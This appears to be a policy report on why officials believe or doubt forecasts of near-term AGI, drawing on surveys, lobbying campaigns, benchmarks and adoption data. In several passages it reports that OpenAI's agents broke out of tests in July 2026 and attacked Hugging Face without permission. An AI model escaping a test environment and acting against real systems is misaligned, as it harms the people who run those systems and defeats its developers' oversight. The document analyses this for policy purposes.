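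Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for this purpose in 1972, under a board of about a dozen legislators balanced between the parties. Committee chairs requested studies, and the office produced some 750 reports in its 23-year history. It provided longer and more technical analysis than two other agencies that advise Congress, according to the office's *The OTA Legacy*. The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), mainly evaluated existing programmes, and the Congressional Research Service answered questions quickly.

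The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, after Republicans led by Newt Gingrich took control of the House and set out to shrink government. Senator Connie Mack, who helped lead the effort to close it, argued that the other two agencies and the National Academy of Sciences could take over its role. John Gibbons, who had run the office for 14 years, blamed hostility to science among some members. He also said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," apparently meaning that no single group in Congress had a strong reason to save it. A press report in the OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* gives both sides.

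Mack's prediction did not hold up well. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, found that the GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. The OTA had averaged 33 reports a year, though some were probably much shorter than a full assessment. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 and planned to expand it to 140. The team now has more than 100 people, and Kosar calls it "better than nothing".

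Congress could bring the OTA back without a new law, because the office still exists in statute and lacks only funding (Graves and Schuman 2019, *Fact Sheet*). It cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money, and Graves now thinks an equivalent would need closer to $100 million. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48 million on lobbying in 2025, though Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI. Kosar thinks members hesitate because voters already believe Congress has too many staff.

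Technical advice can be fast. Germany, which kept its equivalent of the OTA, had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release. But good advisers can still be wrong about the future. If Congress had asked the OTA about AGI in 2016, it would probably have received much the same answer that JASON gave the Pentagon.

Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress place technologists in the offices of members of Congress. Critics say these programmes often have ties to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, but asks why Congress does not hire such people itself.

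### Products that impress and disappoint

The clearest measured change in officials' opinions followed the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could try. American local officials were much more pessimistic about AI a few months after the release than before it, though other events may have contributed. IST's evidence on changing minds is much weaker. Several respondents mentioned that their timelines had shortened in recent months, but IST asked each person only once.

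In 2026 the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research (42 percent) or writing and editing (40 percent). The share who said AI informs their view of a topic rose from 17 percent in 2025 to 27 percent. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69 versus 57 percent) and less likely to avoid it in their daily work (5 versus 13 percent).

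Penta measured how often policymakers use AI and whether they think it influences them, but not what they have learned about AI from using it. An aide may think expert-level AI is close after a chatbot drafts a good memo in a minute, then think it is far away after the chatbot invents a court case. Frequent use also doesn't seem to go with alarm, at least when comparing the parties. Democrats use AI less, but most of the members who called for urgent action after Jacob Coxon's resignation were Democrats.

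These habits also make government's dependence on industry harder to see. An aide who refuses to meet OpenAI's lobbyists may still ask ChatGPT to summarise a bill that would regulate OpenAI.

Disappointing products can lower expectations just as quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users thought it was a smaller advance than they had been led to expect. Within days, David Sacks said that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AGI was "not a super useful term".

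METR's measurements showed no such slowdown. GPT-5's time horizon was more than three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than six months earlier. The disappointed users weren't necessarily wrong, because they may have wanted a better writer or companion, and METR tests mostly technical tasks. But anyone who concluded in August 2025 that progress had stalled was comparing GPT-5 more with its publicity than with earlier models.

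It is hard to say how many policymakers drew that conclusion, because nobody seems to have surveyed officials just before and just after GPT-5's release. At the Capitol meeting six weeks later, some participants thought AGI too distant or too vague to deserve attention, while several observed that experts' timelines kept getting shorter. The Federation of American Scientists reports broad agreement that the uncertainty was a reason to plan early. However, people who had lost interest in AGI because of GPT-5 were unlikely to attend a meeting about it.

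### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has left an unusually detailed record of trying to change legislators' minds. Its staff started with no contacts in the British Parliament, but by February 2026 ControlAI's García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to legislators in person. ControlAI asked legislators to sign a statement that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should pass binding rules for the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

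In an evaluation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared this campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked it among the fastest and cheapest. They disclose an obvious conflict of interest, since both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft.

Their figures make the campaign look less successful than their conclusion does. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so ControlAI won over about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, which is two and a half times as fast. That campaign had a popular cause and famous supporters, so ControlAI may still have done the harder job. But the 16 months are counted from December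 2024, and García Martínez says that ControlAI began asking for signatures in September 2024, which would make its pace slower still.

According to the evaluation, about 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not support the campaign before a meeting signed as a result. Some of them might have signed anyway, since a politician who agrees to meet ControlAI may already be worried about AI. If ControlAI held about 160 meetings, as the evaluation's figures suggest, those meetings can account for at most 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so must have come some other way.

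Many of these legislators may have followed their colleagues. García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters started introducing her to other members, and people signed more readily once they saw names they trusted. She also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes. Her account is plausible and unusually candid for a campaigner's, but it doesn't establish how much each cause contributed. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by randomly choosing half of the MPs who agree to meet, briefing them at once, and briefing the rest three months later. It could then compare how many in each half had signed before the second round began.

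Even when a briefing persuades a legislator to sign the statement, the signature reveals little about how soon they expect advanced AI, because the statement gives no date and attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company executives. But the briefings have clearly led legislators to discuss the subject. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits ControlAI's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which the group's own staff testified.

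Ministers can act sooner than backbenchers, and they hear mostly from companies. The evaluators counted 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department's meetings about AI, industry voices outnumbered others by nearly nine to one. The comparison with ControlAI is somewhat unfair, because the group concentrates on legislators and meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

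### Demonstrations and incidents

Some politicians have reacted strongly to seeing AI imitate a person. In May 2023, Senator Blumenthal opened a hearing with a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Later that year, a senior White House aide told the Associated Press that President Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by fake images of himself and by voice cloning. The aide was promoting Biden's executive order on AI, so he had reason to stress the president's alarm. Demonstrations also show only what AI can do under conditions the presenter has chosen. For example, Blumenthal's audience heard one convincing clone but did not learn how many worse ones his staff had discarded.

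In July and August 2026, AI companies disclosed several unplanned incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and acted against real computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) relays reports that OpenAI took a week to notice. By then the FBI had already heard about the attack. Evidence can therefore fail to reach policymakers because a developer does not know what its own system has done.

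The political response was quick by the usual standards. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. By 3 August, members of a House subcommittee had asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Hawley sent the company 16 questions in September, but the answers were not due until 1 October, ten weeks after the disclosure.

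These letters show that the incidents changed what politicians did, but it is much less clear whether the incidents also changed what politicians believe about AI. IST's survey closed too early to measure the effect, though it can serve as a baseline if IST repeats it. In Britain, Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that she "could not believe" how far down the news she had to scroll to find the story. Ahmed put the campaign's support at "more than 125" lawmakers on 30 July, almost the same as in May. This suggests that few lawmakers signed immediately after the incidents, unless the campaign was quoting an old figure.

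People can also draw different lessons from the same incident. Someone who expects rapid progress may see agents that can get into a well-defended company, while a sceptic may see careless engineers who failed to secure a test. Hawley wanted tests for superhuman AI long before the attack, but it was OpenAI's conduct that he called "reckless".

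## Doubts about the technology and the speed of its adoption

People in policy who doubt that AI will soon match experts usually say that earlier forecasts failed, that today's systems make too many mistakes for government work, that current methods cannot produce general intelligence, or that organisations take decades to adopt new technology. Events in 2026 have greatly weakened the claim that AI progress has stalled. They have weakened the argument about slow adoption much less, and a person can accept that argument while expecting very fast progress in AI itself.

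### Earlier forecasts failed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that AI researchers have often predicted breakthroughs that did not arrive on time, and that today's predictions will probably fail too because they come from similar people with similar confidence. He described the history of AI as "this obsession of people being overly optimistic" before finding the problem harder than they thought. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, calls this probably the best summary of the prospects for general intelligence.

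Skeptics usually cite the AI winters, self-driving cars and radiologists. In the 1970s, and again from the late 1980s, funders cut support for AI research because it had not delivered what researchers had promised. In 2016 the president of the taxi company Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, and by 2021 they provided almost none. Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

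These forecasts failed for different reasons. The AI winters are the best comparison for someone who expects progress to stall, because the systems of those decades did not work well outside narrow demonstrations. Driverless cars handled ordinary roads fairly early but took many more years to handle rare events, which mattered because one driving mistake can kill. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, so the technology did work, but later than forecast.

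Hinton's mistimed forecast about radiology is better evidence that jobs change slowly than that the technology improves slowly. AI systems now outperform doctors on some diagnostic benchmarks, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton later said that he had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

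The best reply is that sceptics have a poor record too, though people seldom collect their mistakes. In 2021 *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, a report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study, suggested that the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". ChatGPT, which uses deep learning, came out the next year. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that language models showed no signs of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. METR's 50% time horizon has grown more than fourfold from GPT-5, released a month later, to Claude Mythos Preview.

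The record of failed forecasts is still a sensible place to start. To take invented numbers, suppose that one in ten comparable forecasts came true, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the progress of the past three years is five times as likely if the forecast of rapid progress is right as if it is wrong. The odds then become 5 to 9, a probability of 36 percent. A sceptic might say that the recent progress is only twice as likely, which would give 18 percent. The argument from past failures can therefore make rapid progress less likely than not, but it can't justify ignoring the possibility unless the recent progress is almost worthless as evidence.

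### Mistakes in government work

A tax office or an army needs systems that work nearly every time. One argument is that today's AI is not that reliable, so officials can treat claims of expert-level AI as hype.

In their open answers, many of the national-security practitioners in the IST survey agreed that the technology was unreliable. One complained of "almost total reliance on LLMs, which are highly unreliable". Many thought that language models would always invent facts, so a person would have to check their work in detail. One respondent wanted no AI at all in national-security or intelligence decisions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no percentages for these views.

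Few respondents thought AI was useless. When IST asked which functions could benefit most from AI, 78 percent chose cybersecurity and defence and 73 percent chose intelligence analysis and early warning. Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity for the US military. Among the 42 people who answered the optional section on cybersecurity, 92 percent thought existing agents could find software vulnerabilities faster than experts, and 82 percent thought agents could match human experts on specific tasks.

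Both opinions can be right, because AI is good at some things and bad at others that seem easier. Negele and colleagues report that AI models in 2025 achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but had trouble detecting a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. Anthropic's Claude could sometimes automate hours of difficult programming but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business.

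METR's *80% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, gives some idea of how much reliability matters. For Claude Mythos Preview it is 3.1 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, METR's success curve has a steepness b of about 0.84 and can be used to calculate the task length at higher success rates.

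| Success rate required | Task length | Time until that length reaches 16 hours, if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | already there |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | about 30 minutes | 20 months |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | 31 months |

The last two rows are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and a few badly designed tasks could change them a lot. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the task lengths at 95% and 99% are even shorter. METR tests mostly technical tasks, so the table is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a disputed pension claim.

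Even so, the table shows why an agency might find a model with a 16-hour time horizon disappointing. An agency that can tolerate one failure in a hundred could trust it only with tasks that take a person a few minutes. But if the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape, the same agency would have a model that meets its standard on 16-hour tasks in less than three years. Today's mistakes are therefore a good reason not to hand over the work now, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will be unreliable in 2030.

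The 80% horizon has been growing, and Mythos Preview's is about twice the previous best. But METR's later tests give the sceptics some support, because models improved less on work that needs judgment, which is common in government.

An agency can also use an unreliable system if someone can check the results quickly. Suppose an official takes an hour to write a letter, and AI gets it right 80 percent of the time. If the official can check a draft in five minutes and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, the average letter takes 17 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, which is longer than writing the letter without AI. These figures assume that the official catches every mistake. People under pressure may not, and 62 percent of those who answered IST's section on nuclear weapons ranked excessive trust in AI's output among the top risks of using it in nuclear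 command.

Unreliability is less reassuring about misuse, because a model too unreliable for an interior ministry to use may still be good enough for people attacking the ministry. A benefits office has to get each claim right, while a hacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. In practice retrying helps less than this, because attempts are not fully independent. In METR's tests, for example, GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks.

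### Whether current methods can reach general intelligence

Some doubters accept that AI has improved quickly but think that current methods will stop producing improvements. They argue that companies made models better mainly by making them larger, that the gains from size are shrinking, and that general intelligence requires abilities that further growth will not provide.

The most cited evidence is a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society for AI researchers, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, quotes its finding that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Salvaggio and Brookings both use the survey to argue that policymakers should doubt claims that AGI is near.

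However, the result does not support Salvaggio's title, because the question was about a method and gave no date. A respondent could think that scaling will fail and still predict AGI by 2030, because they expect somebody to find a better method in 2027. Brookings itself cites David Silver and Richard Sutton, who think that AI should learn from its own interactions with the world instead of mainly from human data. They are proposing a way to reach general intelligence, not arguing that it is far away.

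Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a current approach. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of similar arguments, used "current methods" to mean known techniques that need no "qualitatively new ideas". By that definition, the reasoning models of 2026 might count as a current approach, since they combine deep learning with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and researchers had both in 2019. Someone who took the current approach to mean building larger chatbots would call the same models a new approach.

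The 76 percent figure also depends on who answered. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, and just over 55 percent took the questions on reasoning while 31 percent took those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions attracted a share in that range, the figure is a percentage of roughly 150 to 260 people, not of all 475.

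Many of these researchers favour *symbolic* AI, which uses explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 percent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. They may know something neural network enthusiasts have forgotten, or they may be defending the methods they have spent their careers on. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a separate logic program, which counts somewhat against their view.

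Brookings and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also cite an experiment in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but their performance collapsed when there were more. But a tower of n discs needs 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics replied that the models failed partly because they ran out of room to write the moves down, and that they could write a short computer program that solved the puzzle. Apple's researchers had a good counterargument, which was that giving the models the solution method hardly helped. The experiment shows that the models of early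 2025 were bad at writing out very long procedures step by step. It is weak evidence about what a model can do when it is allowed to use a computer.

A better test of these doubts is to check what has happened to each limitation that Brookings lists from the AAAI report.

| Limitation listed in 2025 | Later evidence | Overcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning and reasoning | 50% time horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 for Mythos Preview | Largely, on well-specified technical tasks |
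| Generalising beyond training data | Gold-medal scores on new Olympiad problems, but failures on logical trick questions | Partly |
| Continual learning | In September 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still list forgetting old tasks after new training | No |
| Memory and recall | Agents keep records of their earlier actions and look things up | Partly, with outside tools |
| Causal and counterfactual reasoning | Negele and colleagues report mistakes about basic physics in 2025 | Unclear |
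| Embodiment and real-world interaction | Negele and colleagues report that robots lagged behind and that impressive demonstrations often relied on remote control | Not by late 2025 |

The table supports each side in part. Long tasks were a central weakness in early 2025, and progress on them has been much faster than the doubters suggested. But a model that forgets old skills when it learns new ones would be a poor replacement for an employee, who is expected to improve at the job. Companies may be able to work around this with notes and search tools, as they have with memory, but nobody knows how well this will work.

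Brookings also argued that exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite system. This is true, but we can't infer from it when the growth will end. By then, companies had started letting models compute for longer before answering, and Brookings objected that the gains were small and limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding. The gains have since been large, but METR tests many of the same skills, so the gains may still be narrow.

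The Brookings commentary's boldest claim was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. As of 2026, this looks wrong about technicians' work, because models now complete many of METR's machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person hours. The claim looks more plausible about scientists' work, because METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them.

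Other objections depend on what general intelligence means. Brookings cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that general intelligence requires sentience and that language models have no mechanism for feeling anything. She may be right about the models, but a finance ministry doesn't need to know whether AI can feel anything to judge whether it will replace tax lawyers. LeCun and Jacob Browning argued that a system "trained on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. They may also be right, but the leading models of 2025 already processed images, sound and video.

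### Why adoption may take decades

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the most influential version of the argument about adoption. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control and that its effects on the economy and society will probably take decades to arrive. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant.

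"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion. Methods can progress very fast. Product development is slower, because developers discover many faults only when people use the product, and in dangerous work they have to expand its use gradually. The paper gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a later study. Diffusion is slower still, because people have to learn new skills, managers have to reorganise work, and regulators and courts have to decide who is responsible for mistakes.

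Those who expect slow adoption cite electricity as their main precedent. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took until the 1920s.

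IST's respondents described the American military in similar terms. Some said incompatible systems and classification rules kept data apart, and one thought success would depend less on computing power or talent than on how the military organises its data. Slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers on obstacles. Other respondents blamed "a culture that confuses caution with control". A better model would not solve these problems by itself, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that several respondents thought determined leaders could solve them.

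The most common objection to the view that adoption will be slow is that AI needs no new factories. A company can give it to every employee over the internet in an afternoon, and six in ten of the federal policymakers and senior staff in Penta's survey already used it daily. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that using a chatbot is not the same as reorganising an office around it. Negele and colleagues note that early evidence on what firms gain from AI agents was inconclusive. Some surveys suggested higher productivity and others almost no effect, with messy company data among the main explanations.

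A more serious objection is that sufficiently capable AI could help with its own adoption. An AI agent might clean up a company's data, write the missing software and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents are weak evidence about this, because no earlier technology could do such work; electric motors, for example, could not redesign a factory. New firms could also organize around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. But an agent cannot give itself a security clearance or change the law on medical liability, so the objection is stronger for advertising agencies than for hospitals and armies.

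AI could also cause great harm, or speed up its own development, without spreading widely. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before any customer has it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when most American firms still didn't use AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on employment, but it doesn't justify being less concerned about cyberattacks.

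AI can advance extremely fast while spreading slowly, because capability and adoption are different things. AI's time horizon doubles about every four months, close to the rate that METR measured from 2023, so it grows fourfold in eight months. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 percent to 22 percent over the eight months to July 2026.

The legislator might still ask whether an increase of four percentage points in eight months is slow. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising at that pace, it would reach half by early 2031 and 90 percent by late 2037. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. On the simplest such curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor in each period. Here it rose from 18/82 to 22/78,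 a factor of about 1.28. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029 and 90 percent by late 2035.

That is faster than "decades" suggests, but the survey counts a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot the same as an insurer that handles every claim with AI. Even if the figure reached 90 percent in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect most of the reorganisation to come later. To test their forecast, governments would need to know how many working hours AI takes over and how many firms have changed how they work because of it.

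The legislator should use different figures for different decisions. The time horizon is more relevant to a bill on protecting hospitals from AI-assisted hackers, because hackers can start using a model before the average firm does. The adoption figures matter more for a forecast of payroll-tax revenue in 2030, since a model can put people out of work only if employers use it.

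## Doubts about the forecasters and about AGI as a planning concept

Many people in policy distrust forecasts of early AGI because the best-known ones come from companies that profit if others believe them. Others think AGI is too vague a concept to guide a law or a budget. No test result can settle either complaint, because a company whose products are improving fast can still exaggerate the pace, and the term AGI would remain vague even if models improved.

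Both complaints are partly valid. An executive's forecast is weak evidence, but the motive behind it does not prove it wrong. Planners can still use the concept of AGI, although it would be a bad trigger for a law.

### Who gains when people think AGI is near

The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in big technology companies, argues that AGI is central to the industry's sales pitch. Large models need enormous spending on chips and data centres, and investors will pay more for a product that might one day do nearly everything. The promise of AGI also makes AI seem inevitable, because if one company does not build it, another will. AI Now thinks this has given governments an excuse not to regulate existing systems, and has made the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump.

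Its best example is a contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that definition by selling a vast number of mediocre chatbots, or miss it with a system that does every desk job if competition had driven down the price.

In *The Myth of AGI*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests or ideology of the people trying to build it. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argues that AI companies have to tell investors that AI will transform the world, but that the more it does, the less sense it makes to leave it in private hands. He thinks the companies deal with this problem by supporting ethics centres and safety work, nearly always as an alternative to legislation.

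Some executives have also stressed competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration. In it, Wang told the president that America must win "the AI War". Scale AI sold data services to AI developers and the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if Trump agreed. But two months later Wang co-wrote a paper with no obvious commercial motive, warning that any state that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage.

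Republicans who distrust the companies usually suspect a different motive. When AI companies asked for regulation in September 2026, Vice President Vance called it a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion article that cites the Associated Press. David Sacks had called the panic a political ploy, and Representative Brad Knott suspected that big companies wanted rules to hold back smaller ones, which can less easily afford expensive safety tests.

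In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) accepts both theories. He argues that AI companies gain from the hype and from safety rules that would make it harder for new firms to compete. He adds that defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit when people fear that China or Russia will win the race for superintelligence.

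AI Now thinks the companies talk about AGI to avoid regulation, while Vance thinks they use their warnings to get it. Both could be true of a company that supports strict rules for future systems and opposes any for the products it sells now. But if critics can find a selfish motive whether a company supports a law or opposes it, the motive does little to explain the company's position.

A better test is which companies a proposed rule would burden. OpenAI could easily afford a flat licence fee of $20 million, but the fee would close most startups, so a proposal like that would support Knott's suspicion. A rule that covers only models trained with vast computing power, like Biden's 2023 order, would not affect most startups. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside auditors the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own employees, on a permanent basis, and asked competitors to do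 the same. Anthropic would take on that burden first, which fits Vance's theory poorly, although the company may also have expected to improve its reputation.

### Warnings that cost the speaker money

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Alexander (2026), gives the fullest reply to the motive argument. He points out that Amodei was debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon also gave up equity when he left Anthropic. Alexander helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, so he is not neutral, but readers can check most of these facts independently.

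People rarely give up that much money for a claim they think is false, so these resignations are good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence that the claim is true. They also give a biased picture of what insiders think, because an employee who believes AGI is forty years away has no reason to resign in protest. Salvaggio notes that few students would train for a career building something they considered impossible. People at AI companies may therefore be sincere but still a poor sample of expert opinion.

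Alexander also cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. He concludes that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as experts who have them.

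But this only shows agreement about danger. People outside the companies usually expect AGI much later than company leaders, some of whom expect it within one to four years. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050. Even the IST survey's national-security respondents, who are unusually interested in AI, gave 2032. Company leaders see new models a few months before outsiders do, which can hardly explain a gap of two decades. The motive argument is therefore much stronger against a claim that AGI will arrive in 2028 than against a claim that it could be dangerous.

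Doubters can have financial interests too. Yann LeCun says he is not worried about extinction, and he runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. A policymaker who dismissed everyone with a financial stake would have to dismiss some of the best-known sceptics as well as the company leaders.

A claim may be true even if the person making it has a stake in it. Suppose a chief executive would announce that AGI is near regardless of what he believed. His announcement would then not be evidence either way, so a minister who had put the chance of early AGI at 20 percent should keep it there rather than lower it to 5 percent because she disliked his motives.

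Drug regulators face the same problem. A company profits if people think its vaccine works, so regulators ask for trial data instead of trusting the company or assuming it is lying. Governments are badly placed to do this with AI. One IST respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

Incidents can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a company's forecast. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, accepts that OpenAI's software got out of its test and attacked Hugging Face's website. The article reasonably complains that words such as "agents" and "messages" make software sound like people, but the attack should worry people who run websites regardless of the wording.

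### An undefined finish line

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomes the omission. It calls AGI an "arbitrary term" that may matter to industry insiders but is irrelevant to the main questions about how a country should develop and use AI.

The definition of AGI can change within a single conversation. Salvaggio found that in Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, it shifted from AI that could do basically anything a person does at a computer, only better, to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and then to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last version could include a calculator. Company leaders also disagree, and a system might meet one leader's definition but not another's.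 Amodei has described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn applied this objection to national strategy in a 2025 essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs, which Vandenbroeck reproduces in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They argue that because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI, any policy built around reaching it is "inherently dubious". They compare competition with China to a marathon and want Washington to concentrate on using AI well. They recommend training public employees, modernising government data systems and spending billions of dollars on procurement.

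Horowitz and Kahn do not want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they admit that some of the policies they favour would also bring it closer. Part of their case is now out of date. They wrote that the best models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning, but models have since improved greatly at long technical tasks. Their doubts about how to tell when AGI has arrived do not depend on their assessment of the models, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) raises the same question.

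Several respondents to the IST survey also rejected the concept, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many. One said that AGI and superintelligence were not useful constructs for policy. Another expected companies to keep manipulating the definitions "to create hype for investment". A third argued that the government could improve its national-security AI without judging how likely AGI is. That argument seems right for buying translation software for next year, but it is less convincing for recruiting 5,000 translators for thirty-year careers, because the number needed depends heavily on what AI will be able to do.

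Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises a related argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AGI is not an "actionable threshold", because AI's important effects will depend on long-term diffusion rather than a sudden breakthrough. If they are right, a government could know the exact day AGI arrived and still not know when to expect job losses.

The usual reply is that governments often have to make rules about vague things. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit even though nobody can say which drink makes a driver drunk. They could likewise base AI rules on particular, testable abilities. Defining a broad concept is harder, as the changing definition of superintelligence in Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill shows.

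### A worked example: a threshold for hacking

Hacking is a good test case for this, because people who disagree about AGI can agree that hacking matters. Of the IST respondents who rated cyber risks, 90 percent rated AI-assisted discovery and use of software flaws as a high or critical risk. A year after *Stop Obsessing Over AGI*, CNAS itself published a piece by other researchers who called OpenAI's July 2026 incident a warning shot that Washington must not ignore.

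A hypothetical law could require a developer to alert the national cybersecurity agency, and keep a new model from customers for 30 days, if the model can take full control of a simulated hospital network without human help in at least 20 percent of attempts. Even at a 20 percent success rate, a criminal who could make ten independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

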